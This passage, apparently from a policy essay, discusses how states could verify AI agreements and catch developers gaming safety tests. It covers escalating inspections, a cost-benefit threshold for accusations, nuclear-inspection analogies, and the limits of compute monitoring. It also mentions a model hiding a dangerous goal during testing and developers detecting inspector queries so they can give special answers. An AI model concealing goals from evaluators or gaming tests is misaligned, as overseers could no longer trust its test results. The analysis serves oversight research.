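Baker and colleagues propose similar steps for AI agreements. They expect some technical tests to reveal anomalies that have legitimate explanations, and a score gap fits that description. The verifier would first ask for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides. It could then investigate the organisation more closely, for instance by interviewing more staff or sampling more of its work. If that didn't settle the matter, it could ask for more intrusive access, and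 in an emergency for the computers to be switched off while it investigates. Any of these steps would burden an honest developer, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

How much evidence a state needs for each step depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability of gaming, *B* the benefit of taking the step if the suspicion is right, and *C* the harm if it is wrong. The step is worth taking if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

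*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a private question does 10 units of good when the suspicion is right and 1 unit of harm when it is wrong, it is justified once the suspicion has about a 9% chance of being right. If a public accusation does the same good but 30 units of harm when wrong, it needs a 75% chance. In the invented example, the accuser could reasonably have asked its question before seeing any gap. A corrected gap is just enough evidence to accuse the developer publicly, but the probability that the government is responsible is only 30%, which is too low to accuse the government.

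The comparison with nuclear testing has limits. Scientists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by the shape of the signal, but accidental and deliberate contamination can produce identical scores. Members of the test-ban treaty also share one set of sensors, whereas each government would rely on its own AI test. However, an AI test can be repeated on the same model if the developer keeps an unaltered copy. It would therefore be useful to start by asking the developer to preserve the model and its training data.

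Nuclear inspectors also combine several kinds of evidence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency uses accounts of nuclear material, site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The agency leaves punishment to others and, as Baker and colleagues note, mainly reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council. If an AI agreement copied this division, the state that ran the test wouldn't decide what the result meant.

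A refusal to cooperate can also count as evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a state that obstructs inspectors may be presumed to have something to hide. The presumption would be weaker for AI, because a developer has commercial reasons to protect its training data from a foreign rival whether or not it gamed the test.

### Behavioural tests in proposed AI agreements

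Researchers who design verification for AI agreements mostly rely on evidence other than score gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers tracking and controlling the chips that train AI models. Baker and colleagues include behavioural tests, and one of their sample rules would require states to test powerful models regularly for risks to international security. But they mainly want to verify which model, data and code a developer used, so that inspectors know they are testing the right thing. They treat the design of good tests as a separate, unsolved problem. They also warn that a dishonest developer might recognise an inspector's questions sent through a public website, from the wording or the network address, and give special answers.

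*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes model evaluations as "somewhat insufficient" for judging what advanced AI systems can do and "very insufficient" for judging how they tend to behave. Safety scores mostly concern how a system tends to behave.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that good behaviour on tests can't prove a model has no dangerous goal, because a model that hides such a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain ability or treats groups of people differently. By that standard, a fresh test could support the claim that a model refuses a certain kind of request less often than its developer reported, but not the claim that the model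 is safe.

One proposal is to add evidence from inside the model, including comparisons of the model before and after a stage of training. Such a comparison would be very useful in a dispute about gaming, because an inspector with both versions could measure how well the safety training had carried over to fresh requests. But outside testers don't normally get that kind of access, even in their own country.

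Monitoring computing power, which many proposals rely on, would probably miss test gaming. Baker and colleagues aim to verify activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they acknowledge that small violations could go undetected. Training a finished model on a few thousand test questions takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. It also takes few people, so it is less likely that one of them will report it.

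A whistleblower could still provide the evidence of intent that scores lack. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up because they need no new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would protect people who report dangerous AI activities and cancel contract terms that forbid them to speak. It would also allow inspections of suspected sites on "credible information". Under such wording, a large corrected gap might be enough to justify an inspection, especially if an employee's account supported it.
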